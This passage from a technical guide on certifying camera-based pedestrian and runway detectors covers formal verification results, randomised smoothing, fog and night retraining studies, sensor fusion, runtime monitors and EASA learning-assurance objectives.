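The percentages for brightness and separate changes also match fractions of 36 images, not 40, perhaps because the detector's box was already wrong on the other four. If the total is 36, 86.1% means 31 images.

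The detector returns only the four coordinates of one box. It has no confidence threshold, classes or duplicate removal, so the study leaves out several ways in which a deployed detector's output can change abruptly. Landing systems may also use a second network to find the runway's corners inside the box, and Cohen and colleagues compared their results with separate proofs for such a network. Their detector was provably stable on all tested images up to a brightness shift of 0.002, but the corner network only up to 0.00005, or about one eightieth of a brightness step. The combined system is therefore provably stable only up to the smaller shift.

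### The 2026 verification competition

In VNN-COMP, an annual competition, the organisers run verifiers on the same problems using cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. α,β-CROWN won the main track in July 2026, settling 3,164 of 3,373 problems. It had also won the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code, came second in 2026.

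The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on the problems most relevant to cameras.

| Problem set | Network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Simplified YOLOv2, images of 52 by 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | 100,000 weights, two variable inputs | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million weights, 1.2 million inputs | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | Image classifier, 138 million weights | 18 | 0 | 0 |
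| Traffic signs | Classifiers with weights of +1 or −1 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The YOLO result is the closest to a real detector. A proof shows that under every permitted change to the pixels, at least one box still identifies the same object with a score above the threshold. But the proof covers only the network's raw output, before duplicate boxes are removed, and that step could still discard the correct box and keep a misplaced neighbour. The organisers of the problem set also replaced most of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network, and a 1,280 by 720 image has 341 times as many pixels as the images they used. The time limit averaged five minutes per problem on a computer with one graphics processor.

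The VGG-16 results show that the number of weights alone doesn't determine whether a proof is possible. But some of the 18 VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, so the perfect score doesn't mean the classifier is stable when the whole image changes. On the Collins Aerospace problems, which have about as many inputs as a 640 by 640 colour image, the verifiers found counterexamples but no proofs. Finding a counterexample in a large network is much easier than proving that none exists, because the verifier needs only one bad input.

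Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One of the competition's classifiers for the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs got 83.5% of them right, compared with about 94% for an ordinary ResNet-18. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier's answers were both correct and stable against changes of 2/255 for 66.0% of the photographs. For a wider version of the classifier, 14% of the proof attempts were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

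Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues found that 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. On a set of small transformer classifiers, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, and α,β-CROWN for 123. ACT received full marks, but the set is poor at exposing false proofs because its designers had removed images with known counterexamples. An assessor should ask for confirmation from a second, independently written verifier. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check step by step.

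### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's layers, so it works for detectors that are too large for a verifier. Instead of a strict proof, it gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. For brightness, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image, each with a random brightness shift from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
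3. Report the pedestrian if the detector finds them in more than half of the copies.

Let $p$ be a lower limit on the probability that the detector finds the pedestrian in a random copy. The majority decision then can't change for any brightness shift smaller than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all of 1,000 copies, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.46. With $\sigma = 0.02$, the guaranteed range is 0.049, or about 12 steps out of 255.

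The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the shifts that hide the pedestrian lie at one end of the bell curve. Those shifts would make up at most 0.7% of the curve, so the curve would have to move at least 2.46 standard deviations towards them before they made up half of it.

This argument requires two shifts in a row to act like one larger shift. Uniform brightness changes meet this requirement, and so does haze under the Koschmieder law, because adding haze with rate $\beta_1$ and then $\beta_2$ gives the same image as adding haze with rate $\beta_1+\beta_2$. Saturation breaks the rule, because darkening an overexposed pixel doesn't restore the lost brightness information.

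*Detection as Regression* (2020) adds random pixel noise to copies of an image and uses the median position of each box edge, since a majority vote can't produce a position. If the image changes by up to one standard deviation of the noise, the true median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original positions. The developer can then calculate the worst possible overlap with the correct box without retraining the detector. Because the method uses pixel noise, its guarantees cover small pixel changes but not haze or darkness.

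Smoothing takes a lot of computation in use. At 30 frames per second, 1,000 copies per frame means 30,000 detector runs each second. A developer can't avoid this by smoothing only during the assessment, because the guarantee applies to the majority decision and wouldn't cover a vehicle that runs the detector once per frame.

### Ranges defined by generative networks

Rain streaks and drops on a lens have no formula with just a few parameters. A generative network can instead turn a few numbers into an image, and the verifier treats the generator and the camera network as one long network.

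VNN-COMP includes one such problem set for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 properties and found a counterexample to the other.

In another set of properties, a generator network draws a vehicle at a requested distance, with four more inputs varying the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. The generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance, so a counterexample isn't enough to tell which network is at fault.

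These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce within the range, and no others. If the generator never learned to reproduce headlight glare on a wet road, the proof does not cover it. The generator could also erase the vehicle, as image-repainting networks sometimes do. The developer therefore has to test the generator against real images first.

### From one image to a condition cell

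A proof for one image doesn't cover a different pedestrian, such as one in a darker coat. To make a claim about a whole condition cell, the developer has to run the proof on many images and estimate what proportion of similar images are provably stable. If 31 of 36 independent images are, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 73% of similar images are too. The Reykjavík images all show the same airport, so they are not fully independent, and even 73% would be generous. To claim 99% with the same confidence, the developer needs about 300 images, all of them proved. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours of computing for one cell.

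The alteration formula also has to match real weather. Artificial fog was much easier than real fog in the test by Wang and colleagues, so a proof over artificial fog could be mathematically correct and still not reliably predict how the network behaves on a foggy road. The developer therefore has to compare the formula's images with real ones over the whole interval.

The choice of property matters too, because a wrong output can also be provably stable. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each predicted box with the true runway instead of the detector's original box. An assessor should insist on the same comparison, and should also ask how many images the developer left out because the detector was already wrong on the unaltered versions.

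### ForMuLA and ISO/IEC 24029

ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), an April 2023 technical report by EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, is a study of formal methods for aviation and sets no requirements. Its data check divides the operating domain into subspaces and tests whether the data include enough examples in each. In 2026, Stefani and colleagues still described this check as the closest regulatory counterpart to a test of completeness. They criticised the report for leaving the size of the subspaces open and for relying on visual judgement in its own example.

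Collins also supplied VNN-COMP with networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last from several hundred sensor readings. The properties to be checked include whether the estimate stays stable when some readings change by 5 to 40%. Seven verifiers settled all 62 problems in 2026, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to the other 17. Formal methods can therefore already handle some small aviation networks, although EASA notes that the results so far are local, meaning they hold around individual inputs.

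ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, was a draft out for comment in December 2025 and could still change. The draft treats the two approaches as complementary, with formal methods for local changes and statistical methods for exploring the domain more widely.

The draft also requires developers to consider what happens when they adapt a network to its final hardware, for example by using less precise numbers. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues reported that, because of rounding, some counterexamples in VNN-COMP broke a property on one computer but not on another. A proof for a network with 32-bit numbers doesn't apply to an 8-bit version installed in the car.

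## What to do when a condition fails: retrain, add a sensor, or exclude it and watch for it

When a detector misses too many pedestrians in one condition cell, and a lower confidence threshold would cause too many false alarms, the developer can try retraining. If the image has lost the information needed to detect the pedestrians, retraining can't help, and the developer has to add a sensor or exclude the condition from the operational design domain (ODD).

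### Training on the missing condition

The direct remedy is to record images in the missing condition, label them and add them to the training set. Two cheaper substitutes alter labelled images taken in clear conditions, using either simple formulas or a generative network.

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* compares all three. In each experiment, Bosch researchers trained EVA-02 on ACDC's clear images plus one kind of added data, and they repeated each experiment five times. The table gives average precision on ACDC's real images.

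| Added to the clear training images | Night | All bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| Simple alterations | 22.0 | 33.3 |
| Generated weather | 22.1 | 33.9 |
| Real bad weather | 25.6 | 39.1 |

In bad weather, detectors trained on real bad-weather images beat those trained on either substitute by more than five points, and generated weather was hardly better than simple alterations. The comparison included no detector trained on clear images alone, so it can't show how much the substitutes helped. For a network that labels every pixel, which did have that baseline, mean IoU over all conditions was 75.1 with clear images only, 75.9 with simple alterations, 76.5 with altered and generated images together, and 78.3 with real bad-weather images. The substitutes gave a little under half of the gain that real images did. Training on real bad-weather images didn't lower the clear-weather score, which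 went from 78.6 to 78.8.

A developer can't assume that adding images of the failed condition will work best. Real night images raised EVA-02's night score to 24.5, while images of any other single condition left it below 22. But in fog, the detector trained on clear and foggy images scored 44.6, while those trained on clear images plus rain or snow scored about 51. Perhaps the rain and snow images contain more useful examples of vehicles and people.

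Real images are also hard to get. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), a set of drone images, calls collecting them in bad weather "extremely challenging" and uses altered clear-weather images instead. Even the night images in its test set were made from daytime images.

### Repairs that work only in the test

Mohamed and Huang (2026) show in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* how much results on artificial and real tests can differ. They trained Faster R-CNN on 270,000 clear daytime images from the Waymo Open Dataset, then trained it again on the same images with simulated fog. They tested each version in clear weather, in simulated fog with 150 m visibility, and on 1,140 images of real fog from Seeing Through Fog. The table gives mAP on a 100-point scale, averaged over three random seeds.

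| Training images | Clear | Simulated fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 33.5 | 26.4 | 6.5 |
| Simulated fog, 150 m | 29.3 | 31.9 | 6.3 |
| Simulated fog, 50 to 300 m | 30.8 | 31.9 | 5.9 |

Training on foggy images raised scores by 5.5 points in simulated fog, but it gave no gain in real fog and lowered scores by 2.7 to 4.2 points in clear weather. A developer who tested only in simulated fog would report the gain and miss the other two results. The foggy training sets contained no clear images, which probably explains much of the loss in clear weather, so a developer should keep clear images in the training set.

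The scores in real fog are so low that fog can't be the only problem. Seeing Through Fog also has different roads and a different camera. When Mohamed and Huang trained the network on about 800 of the real foggy images, it scored 25.5 on held-out ones. A few hundred images from the right place and camera helped far more than 270,000 simulated ones.

How realistic the simulated fog looked was a poor guide to how useful it was for training. In 440 side-by-side comparisons, people judged the new fog simulation more realistic than an older one 93% of the time, but networks trained first on either simulation and then on real fog scored about the same.

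Repeated tuning can also produce a gain that appears only on the test images. Mohamed and Huang next trained on simulated fog before training on the real foggy images. With the standard learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, this lowered the score from 25.5 to between 23.6 and 24.9. They then tried other rates and scored each on the test images. At ten times the standard rate, the three versions scored 25.7, 26.1 and 26.7. But the test set has only about 170 images, and the comparison network seems to have kept its standard rate, so part of the gain of up to 1.2 points may come from picking the rate that suited these images.

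The Bosch researchers had a similar problem, because they compared 15 versions of their image generator on the same ACDC images they used for the final results. The versions' average precision over all conditions ranged from 31.9 to 33.0, while simple alterations scored 32.5. Choosing the best of 15 could easily account for a lead of half a point.

### Unlabelled images and larger networks

Domain adaptation can use foggy images that a fleet of cars has recorded but nobody has labelled with bounding boxes. It trains the network on labelled clear images while pushing it to produce similar features for the foggy ones.

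Taylor and colleagues list early results on the artificial fog of Foggy Cityscapes. A domain-adaptive version of Faster R-CNN raised mAP from 18.8 to 27.6 in 2018, and a 2023 method raised it from 23.4 to 42.3, close to the 45.6 of a network trained with labels for the foggy images. But when Taylor and colleagues tried the 2023 method on the real fog in DAWN, it scored 20.4, compared with 21.4 for what appears to be the same detector without adaptation.

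Starting from a larger pretrained network can work well without any images of the target weather. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* lists adaptation methods with a mean IoU of 56 to 79 for labelling pixels in ACDC's bad-weather images. Two large pretrained networks reached about 78 without training on those images. The comparison isn't controlled, because the methods start from different networks. Larger networks also need more computation, and these two, with about 300 million weights, must run on the vehicle's computer many times a second.

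*CD-Buffer* (2026) adapts a clear-weather detector while it is in use, again without labels. This causes a problem for certification, because once the network changes, the test results describe an earlier version. The developer then needs evidence about every version the adaptation might produce, including one that has adapted to a long tunnel just before the vehicle drives out into snow.

### Cleaning the image first

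A dehazing program tries to undo the fog before the detector receives the image. Solving the Koschmieder law for the clear brightness $J$ gives

$$J = A + \frac{I-A}{t}$$

For a pedestrian 50 m away in fog with an optical range of 100 m, $t$ is 0.22. Dividing by 0.22 raises the difference between coat and wall from 18 back to 80, but it also multiplies the camera's noise by 4.5. The pedestrian therefore stands out from the noise no better than before, even though the image looks clearer.

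Dehazing can still help if the detector has learned to rely on strong contrast. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, compared dehazing with training on fog. They simulated 666 drives in CARLA, each in clear air and in three densities of fog, and used YOLOv8m to detect vehicles. In clear air the detector had an mAP50 of 69.2.

| Treatment | Fog, 165 m | Fog, 100 m | Fog, 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
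| None | 56.1 | 45.9 | 27.2 |
| DehazeFormer-S, a 2023 neural network | 58.5 | 50.1 | 32.7 |
| Dark Channel Prior, a 2009 formula | 62.7 | 55.7 | 43.8 |
| Detector trained on this fog | 69.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

Dehazing recovered at most half of the loss, while training on fog recovered nearly all of it. Further training on FogDrive's images made DehazeFormer-S much better at reproducing the clear picture, but the detector did no better with it than with the old formula. Developers should therefore judge a dehazer by the detector's misses rather than by how the pictures look.

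The last row needs caution because Panwar and colleagues trained a separate detector for each fog density and tested it in fog from the same simulator. That kind of test gave misleading results in the Waymo experiment. Detection was even better in 100 m fog than in clear air. Panwar and colleagues suggest that fog hid the background clutter while the labelled vehicles, all within 100 m, stayed visible.

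Taylor and colleagues cite another encouraging result, a 2022 system that learns the cleaning filters and the detector together. It raised mAP from 28.8 to 37.1 on RTTS, a set of real hazy photographs. An ordinary detector trained on the same data scored 30.8, so about two of the eight points came from the data and the rest from the filters.

### What lidar, radar and thermal cameras add

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, so it measures distance directly and needs no daylight. In fog, however, the pulse loses strength on the way out and again on the way back:

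$$P \propto e^{-2\alpha R}$$

$P$ is the strength of the reflection relative to clear air, $R$ is the distance and $\alpha$ is the rate at which fog removes the light. With $\alpha$ at 0.03 per metre, the reflection from the pedestrian 50 m away has only 5% of its clear-air strength. Fog near the sensor also reflects some of the pulse. Mohamed and Huang explain that if this reflection is stronger than the pedestrian's, the lidar records a ghost point close to the car. In FogDrive's thickest fog, lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 m.

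Lidar works well as a remedy for darkness, but it is a poor one for thick fog. Snowflakes also cause false points in lidar data, and a wet road can reflect the beam away from the sensor.

Radar uses much longer waves, about 4 mm at 77 GHz. That is a hundred or more times the size of a fog droplet, so fog hardly affects it. Radar also measures how fast an object is approaching. But raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain weakens the signal and adds clutter, and wet snow on the sensor's cover can block it. Radar is also poor at separating objects by direction. If its angular resolution is 2 degrees, the echo from a pedestrian within 1.7 m of a parked van 50 m away may merge with the van's much stronger echo.

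Panwar and colleagues added radar to a detector that already used cameras and lidar. The mAP50 rose from 76.8 to 77.8 in light fog, from 76.1 to 77.3 in moderate fog and from 65.5 to 66.3 in dense fog. The gain is small, and smallest in dense fog, where the detector scored lowest without radar. The experiment is a limited test because the radar faced forwards and covered only 43% of the labelled vehicles, and the simulator didn't model how strongly each vehicle reflects radar. As the researchers describe it, the version with radar also had extra training. They deliberately left the radar signal undisturbed, so the experiment can't show how radar fails.

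A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. It can detect people in complete darkness, and headlight glare doesn't affect it. Its contrast fades when the road is about as warm as the pedestrian's clothes, or when rain has brought everything to a similar temperature. Dense fog blocks much of the radiation. Ordinary glass also blocks it, so the camera can't be mounted behind the windscreen and is exposed to dirt and snow.

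How much a second sensor helps depends on how often both sensors miss the same object. Suppose a camera misses 10% of pedestrians and a radar misses 20%, and their misses are independent. If the car responds to either sensor, it overlooks only 2% of pedestrians but reacts to the false alarms of both. If it waits for both to agree, it has fewer false alarms but overlooks 28%. In practice the misses are often not independent, because a pedestrian half hidden behind a van is difficult for both sensors to detect. So the developer has to count how often both sensors miss the same pedestrian in the same encounter, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

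### The camera-only argument

Tesla, whose system US regulators have investigated over crashes in poor visibility, is the best-known company to rely on cameras alone. The case for this is better than critics often allow. Traffic lights, signs and lane markings are designed to be seen, so a car whose cameras are blind can't drive normally whatever its radar detects. A second sensor adds its own false alarms, and software has to choose which sensor to act on when the two disagree. If it acts on a radar echo from a metal bridge, the car brakes unnecessarily. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on every car, which helps a company collect data on rare weather. People also drive through fog using only their eyes, by slowing down.

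People also do badly in these conditions. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* reports that half of all road deaths happen at night. But cameras are worse than eyes in some respects, especially when deep shadow and low sun appear in the same picture. Critics of the camera-only approach can also argue that disagreement between sensors is useful. If radar detects something solid where the camera detects nothing, the mismatch shows that one of them is wrong. With cameras alone, the detector outputs the same empty list of boxes whether the road is clear or it has missed somebody.

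The two sides are partly talking about different failures. If the network hasn't learned a condition, more camera data can help, and an extra sensor may be unnecessary. More camera data won't help when the image lacks the information, so a camera-only developer has to make the vehicle drive more slowly or exclude the condition. Testing whether the information has been lost is therefore more useful to an assessor than any general argument about how people drive.

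### Excluding the condition

The developer can exclude a condition at higher speeds and still allow it at lower ones. With a reaction time of one second and a friction of 0.4, the stopping-distance formula from the stop-sign tests gives 39 m at 50 km/h and 17 m at 30 km/h. In fog with an optical range of 100 m, a pedestrian keeps 31% of their contrast at 39 m and 60% at 17 m, so the detector may pass at 30 km/h without retraining.

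Either way, the vehicle has to notice when it reaches the limit. This is the job of the run-time monitor, which can work in several ways:

- Weather sensing compares measured conditions with the written ODD. A light sensor, a rain sensor and a calculation of the sun's position are simple to check, but they measure conditions at the car and not in the fog bank 200 m ahead. They also can't react to a parameter that the developer left off the list.
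- Detection of unfamiliar inputs compares each image with the training images. It can react to conditions that nobody listed, but an unfamiliar image isn't necessarily one that the detector gets wrong.
- Uncertainty estimates predict how far off the detector's answer may be. One method trains several networks and measures how much they disagree. If none of them has ever trained on fog, they may all agree on the same mistake.
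- Checks over time look for objects that vanish in the middle of the image or change class from one frame to the next. A pedestrian whom the detector never found can't vanish, so these checks miss the worst case.

### Three monitors for a landing camera

In April 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compared three monitors on the same task. The detector, a small YOLOv5 network, looked for the runway in 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it hadn't trained on. It made an error in 20.2% of the images.

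The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach path. The input monitor measured four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, edges and a measure of disorder) and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training set. The feature monitor rejected results when the detector's internal values fell outside the range recorded for correct detections.

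| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected, as a share of all images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the monitors caught only about seven percentage points more than chance. The input monitor alone did no better than chance, while the feature monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as chance would. The monitors' gains nearly add up, which the paper takes as evidence that they are complementary, but the gains of three random monitors would nearly add up as well.

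These figures make the ODD monitor look somewhat worse than it is, because it is meant to reject images from outside the permitted approach, including ones that the detector gets right.

The same applies to fog, which this system's ODD excludes. In the heaviest artificial fog, the input monitor caught 96% of the errors but rejected 95% of all images, so it worked as a fog detector but was useless for detecting errors. In the lightest fog it rejected only 40% of images, compared with 19% without fog, so a single image could not reliably show whether fog had begun. The feature monitor caught only 27% of the errors in the heaviest fog. The paper concludes that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

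### Predicted uncertainty and the shape of the runway

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that locates the four corners of a runway and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. Training penalises a large error more heavily if the predicted standard deviation was small, and also penalises needlessly large standard deviations. On validation images, the predicted corners were off by 0.8 pixels on average. The predicted uncertainties were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20%.

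Because the network can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar images, Valentin and colleagues add a geometric check that they adapted from satellite navigation:

1. Find the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four corners, given the runway's known dimensions.
2. Calculate where the corners should appear from there.
3. Divide each remaining difference by its predicted standard deviation, square the results and add them up.
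4. Reject the image if the sum exceeds a limit.

Four corners give eight coordinates. Estimating position and attitude uses six, which leaves two for the check. If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, the sum exceeds a value $x$ with probability $e^{-x/2}$. A limit of 13.8 therefore gives one false alarm in 1,000 images.

To test the check, the researchers shifted the far end of the runway by 184 m in the network's outputs, imitating a mistake the network actually makes. The resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. The researchers reported no detection or false-alarm rate and tried no smaller shift, so it's unclear how well the check detects an error of 20 m. It also fails if all four corners shift to where they would appear from another aircraft position, because the geometry then fits perfectly.

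The test was easier than real operation in two ways. The researchers cropped every image around the runway, using its known location. They also split the images at random, so the same runway could appear in both the training and test sets, and the predicted uncertainties may be less accurate for an unfamiliar runway. The April 2026 study used the same dataset but kept all images of each runway in one set.

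### Safety nets

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from August 2026, describes a method that replaces a network's wrong answers instead of raising alerts. The method is applied to two collision-avoidance systems: VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend, and a companion that advises them to turn. The designers started from complete tables of correct advice for a grid of situations. They trained small networks to reproduce the tables, ran the networks at every grid point, and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the software rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and looks for a stored correction. If there is none, it uses the network's advice.

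The networks were right at 99.65% of about 2.2 million points for turning, and at 97.77% of about 36 million points for climbing and descending. The stored corrections cover the other 7,500 and 810,000 points, so the combination catches every error on the grid without false alarms. It takes up about 5 megabytes for turning and 223 megabytes for climbing and descending, while the original tables would need at least 4 gigabytes. Between grid points, the guarantee depends on how good the rounding is.

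Nobody has such a table of right answers for camera images. The method might suit a later stage of the vehicle's software with only a few numeric inputs, such as one that uses distance and speed to choose how hard to brake.

### From the alert to a safe state

A monitor that reacts to single frames raises too many alerts. At 30 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means one false alert about every three seconds. Requiring three flagged frames in a row delays an alert by only a tenth of a second and, if false alarms were independent, would reduce false alerts to about one every nine hours. But false alarms aren't independent, since a low sun can trigger one in every frame for ten minutes, so the developer has to measure the rate on continuous recordings.

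The longer the monitor averages, the farther the car travels before the alert. At 100 km/h, a car covers 28 m every second, so if the monitor averages over two seconds, the car is 56 m into the fog before the alert. If a driver then has ten seconds to take over, the car travels another 280 m at that speed. Throughout that time, the car relies on a detector that has already failed its tests in fog. The car should therefore slow down as soon as the alert comes, and the developer has to test the detector some way beyond the edge of the ODD.

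The response depends on the machine. A car can increase its distance to the car ahead, hand over to an attentive driver, or stop, preferably off the road, because a car that stops in its lane in fog may be hit from behind. An aircraft can't stop, but it can switch to another source of guidance, such as a radio landing system, or the pilot can break off the approach and climb away, which doesn't require finding the runway. If a single frame is rejected, the software can briefly rely on the last few good ones. It should resume normal operation only when conditions are clearly better, or it will keep switching back and forth at the edge of a fog bank.

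False alarms also reduce safety. If the landing monitors had to accept ten independent images in a row, and each image had the 59% chance of passing found in the April 2026 test, only about one approach in 200 would pass. Pilots would soon ignore such a system or turn it off.

### Evidence for the monitor

A developer might argue that only 1 encounter in 10,000 is dangerous because the detector fails in 1 in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of those failures. This is valid only if the 90% was measured on encounters in which the detector failed. A monitor that recognises 90% of foggy images may catch far fewer of the detector's failures, since many of them happen in clear air.

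To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of failures, the developer needs to test it on 29 independent failures and have it catch all of them. If the detector fails once in 1,000 encounters, collecting that many failures takes about 29,000 encounters. The developer can save time by provoking failures in a simulator or a fog chamber, but then has to show that they resemble failures on the road.

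As with the detector, this test needs fresh images and separate results for each condition cell. It should also run the whole sequence, from when fog first appears until the car has stopped, because a monitor can catch every failure and still alert too late for the car to brake in time.

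## What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities approve conventional airborne software by checking how engineers derived it from written requirements. Under DO-178C, the main standard, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until they can write code from them. An assessor can pick a line of code, trace it back to its requirement, and check that a test has run it. For example, "Warn the crew above 10,000 feet" becomes one comparison with two outcomes, which two tests cover.

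Neither check works for a detector. No particular weight implements the requirement "find the runway in haze". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned industry standard, describes this as a gap in the current approach, because the machine develops the low-level design and nobody can trace that design directly to a function. Running every line of code also proves little. The program does almost the same multiplications and additions for every image, so processing one clear-day image runs nearly all of the code, even if the network would miss the runway in fog.

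Werner and colleagues attribute the shortcomings of DO-178 to this shift from requirements to data. EASA (2026) likewise warns, in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next.

### Learning assurance

EASA keeps the traditional method for the rest of the aircraft and adds "learning assurance" for the component that contains the network. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, generalises and is robust.

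Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA draws a W because developers verify the network twice. They test the trained network, convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and then test the converted version for performance, stability and robustness. A separate check at the end confirms that they handled the data and the learning process properly.

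EASA sets out this process as numbered objectives in Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024. Most come with "anticipated means of compliance", the kind of evidence EASA expects to accept. They contain hardly any numerical limits. This is reasonable, because a tolerable miss rate depends on how the aircraft uses the bounding boxes, but it leaves the applicant and the authority a lot to agree on.

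EASA also limits how much can depend on the network. Aviation assigns each function a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will initially refuse learning components at level A or B. Developers can often give lower levels to independent components that back each other up. EASA doesn't allow this inside the learning component, so two different networks at level C can't replace one at level B.

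Even level C is hard to demonstrate by testing alone. It covers failures with "major" effects, which on large aeroplanes should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. The applicant therefore has to combine the network's measured miss rate with the effect of monitors, other sensors and the crew.

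### Data coverage: DM-08

Under EASA's objective DM-08, the applicant confirms that the operational design domain (ODD) and the datasets were appropriate. The evidence includes a reassessment of the ODD and a check that the test set covers all of it "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA doesn't define that level. For a related objective, DM-07, it suggests dividing the domain into cells and counting the data points in each, but says that assessing completeness usually takes extensive expert judgement.

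Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A complete test set has enough images in every cell, but a representative one has them in the proportions met in use, which leaves too few in rare cells. The applicant can draw one sample in those proportions and a separate one for rare cells, as long as they don't mix the two when calculating the overall miss rate.

For safety-related uses, EASA says the test set should have no data point in common with the training and validation sets. Two neighbouring video frames are different data points, so a random split of frames from one landing approach could satisfy this wording and still put the same scene in both the training and test sets. An assessor should ask for a split by airport, day and weather event.

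### Limits set in advance: LM-02

LM-02 covers what the applicant has to settle before training, including the measures of stability and robustness, the acceptable level for each, and the expected performance on all three datasets. EASA anticipates planning documents that explain and justify these choices. It does not set the acceptable levels, saying only that they depend on the use and that the size of the disturbances in a stability test should be representative of the ODD.

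The order in which the documents were written is therefore important evidence. An assessor can compare the plan's date with those of the test results, and ask how each limit follows from the safety assessment. A planned miss rate of 5% means little if nobody has worked out what happens to the aircraft after a miss.

The applicant must also confirm that the network can't learn in service. EASA won't accept online learning at this stage, which rules out detectors that adapt their weights to fog during flight.

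### Generalisation bounds: LM-04 and LM-14

EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds" in LM-04 but does not set the permitted generalisation gap or the confidence level. It acknowledges that bounds calculated from training data are often too loose for large networks, so it also accepts bounds calculated from a separate test set.

Under LM-14, the applicant should verify the bounds using the test set. The test set provides an independent check on a bound calculated from the training data. But most applicants will have to calculate their bound from test images, and a check against those same images can't fail. An assessor should insist on a second, sealed test set for LM-14, preferably from airports and days that appear in no other set.

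The bound must also be on the same quantity as the safety claim. For example, a bound on the share of images with no correct box doesn't limit the error, in metres, of the estimated runway position. Under LM-09, the applicant has to explain any difference between the performance measures used in testing and those used for the bounds.

### The training process: LM-07, LM-08 and LM-11

LM-07 concerns bias and variance, which describe how a family of networks behaves when the developer trains it several times on different samples of data. Bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth. Variance measures how widely the separate predictions scatter around their average. For squared errors, and a true value known exactly,

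$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose the edge of a runway is at pixel 100. Five trainings of a simple network place it at 107, 108, 108, 108 and 109. The bias is 8 and the variance 0.4, so the mean squared error is 64.4. Five trainings of a more flexible network place it at 94, 98, 99, 103 and 106. The bias is 0 and the variance 17.2, so the mean squared error is only 17.2, but any one copy may be six pixels off in either direction.

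EASA expects the applicant to estimate bias and variance by training on different subsets of the data, and to choose a network flexible enough to keep bias low without too much variance. It doesn't say how many training runs are enough. The advice also assumes that variance rises with flexibility, which isn't always true of large networks, because their error on new images can fall again beyond a certain size.

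In LM-08, which covers the chosen network, EASA defines bias and variance differently. Bias is the mean error on the training images, and variance is the spread of that error. A network that has memorised its training images scores zero on both, even if it does badly on new ones. Good figures under LM-08 are therefore not evidence of generalisation, and an assessor should check which definitions an applicant has used.

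In LM-11, EASA asks for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability. It lists the disturbances to consider, including replaced images, labelling errors and different starting weights. It does not specify how much the retrained networks may differ or whether to compare them cell by cell. An assessor should ask for the cell-by-cell comparison, because an overall average can hide underspecification.

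### Stability over the whole domain: LM-12

Under LM-12, the applicant verifies that the trained network is stable over the entire ODD. The test cases should cover normal conditions, edge cases (a rare value of one parameter) and corner cases (rare values of several parameters at once). They should also contain the fluctuations expected in operation, such as sensor noise.

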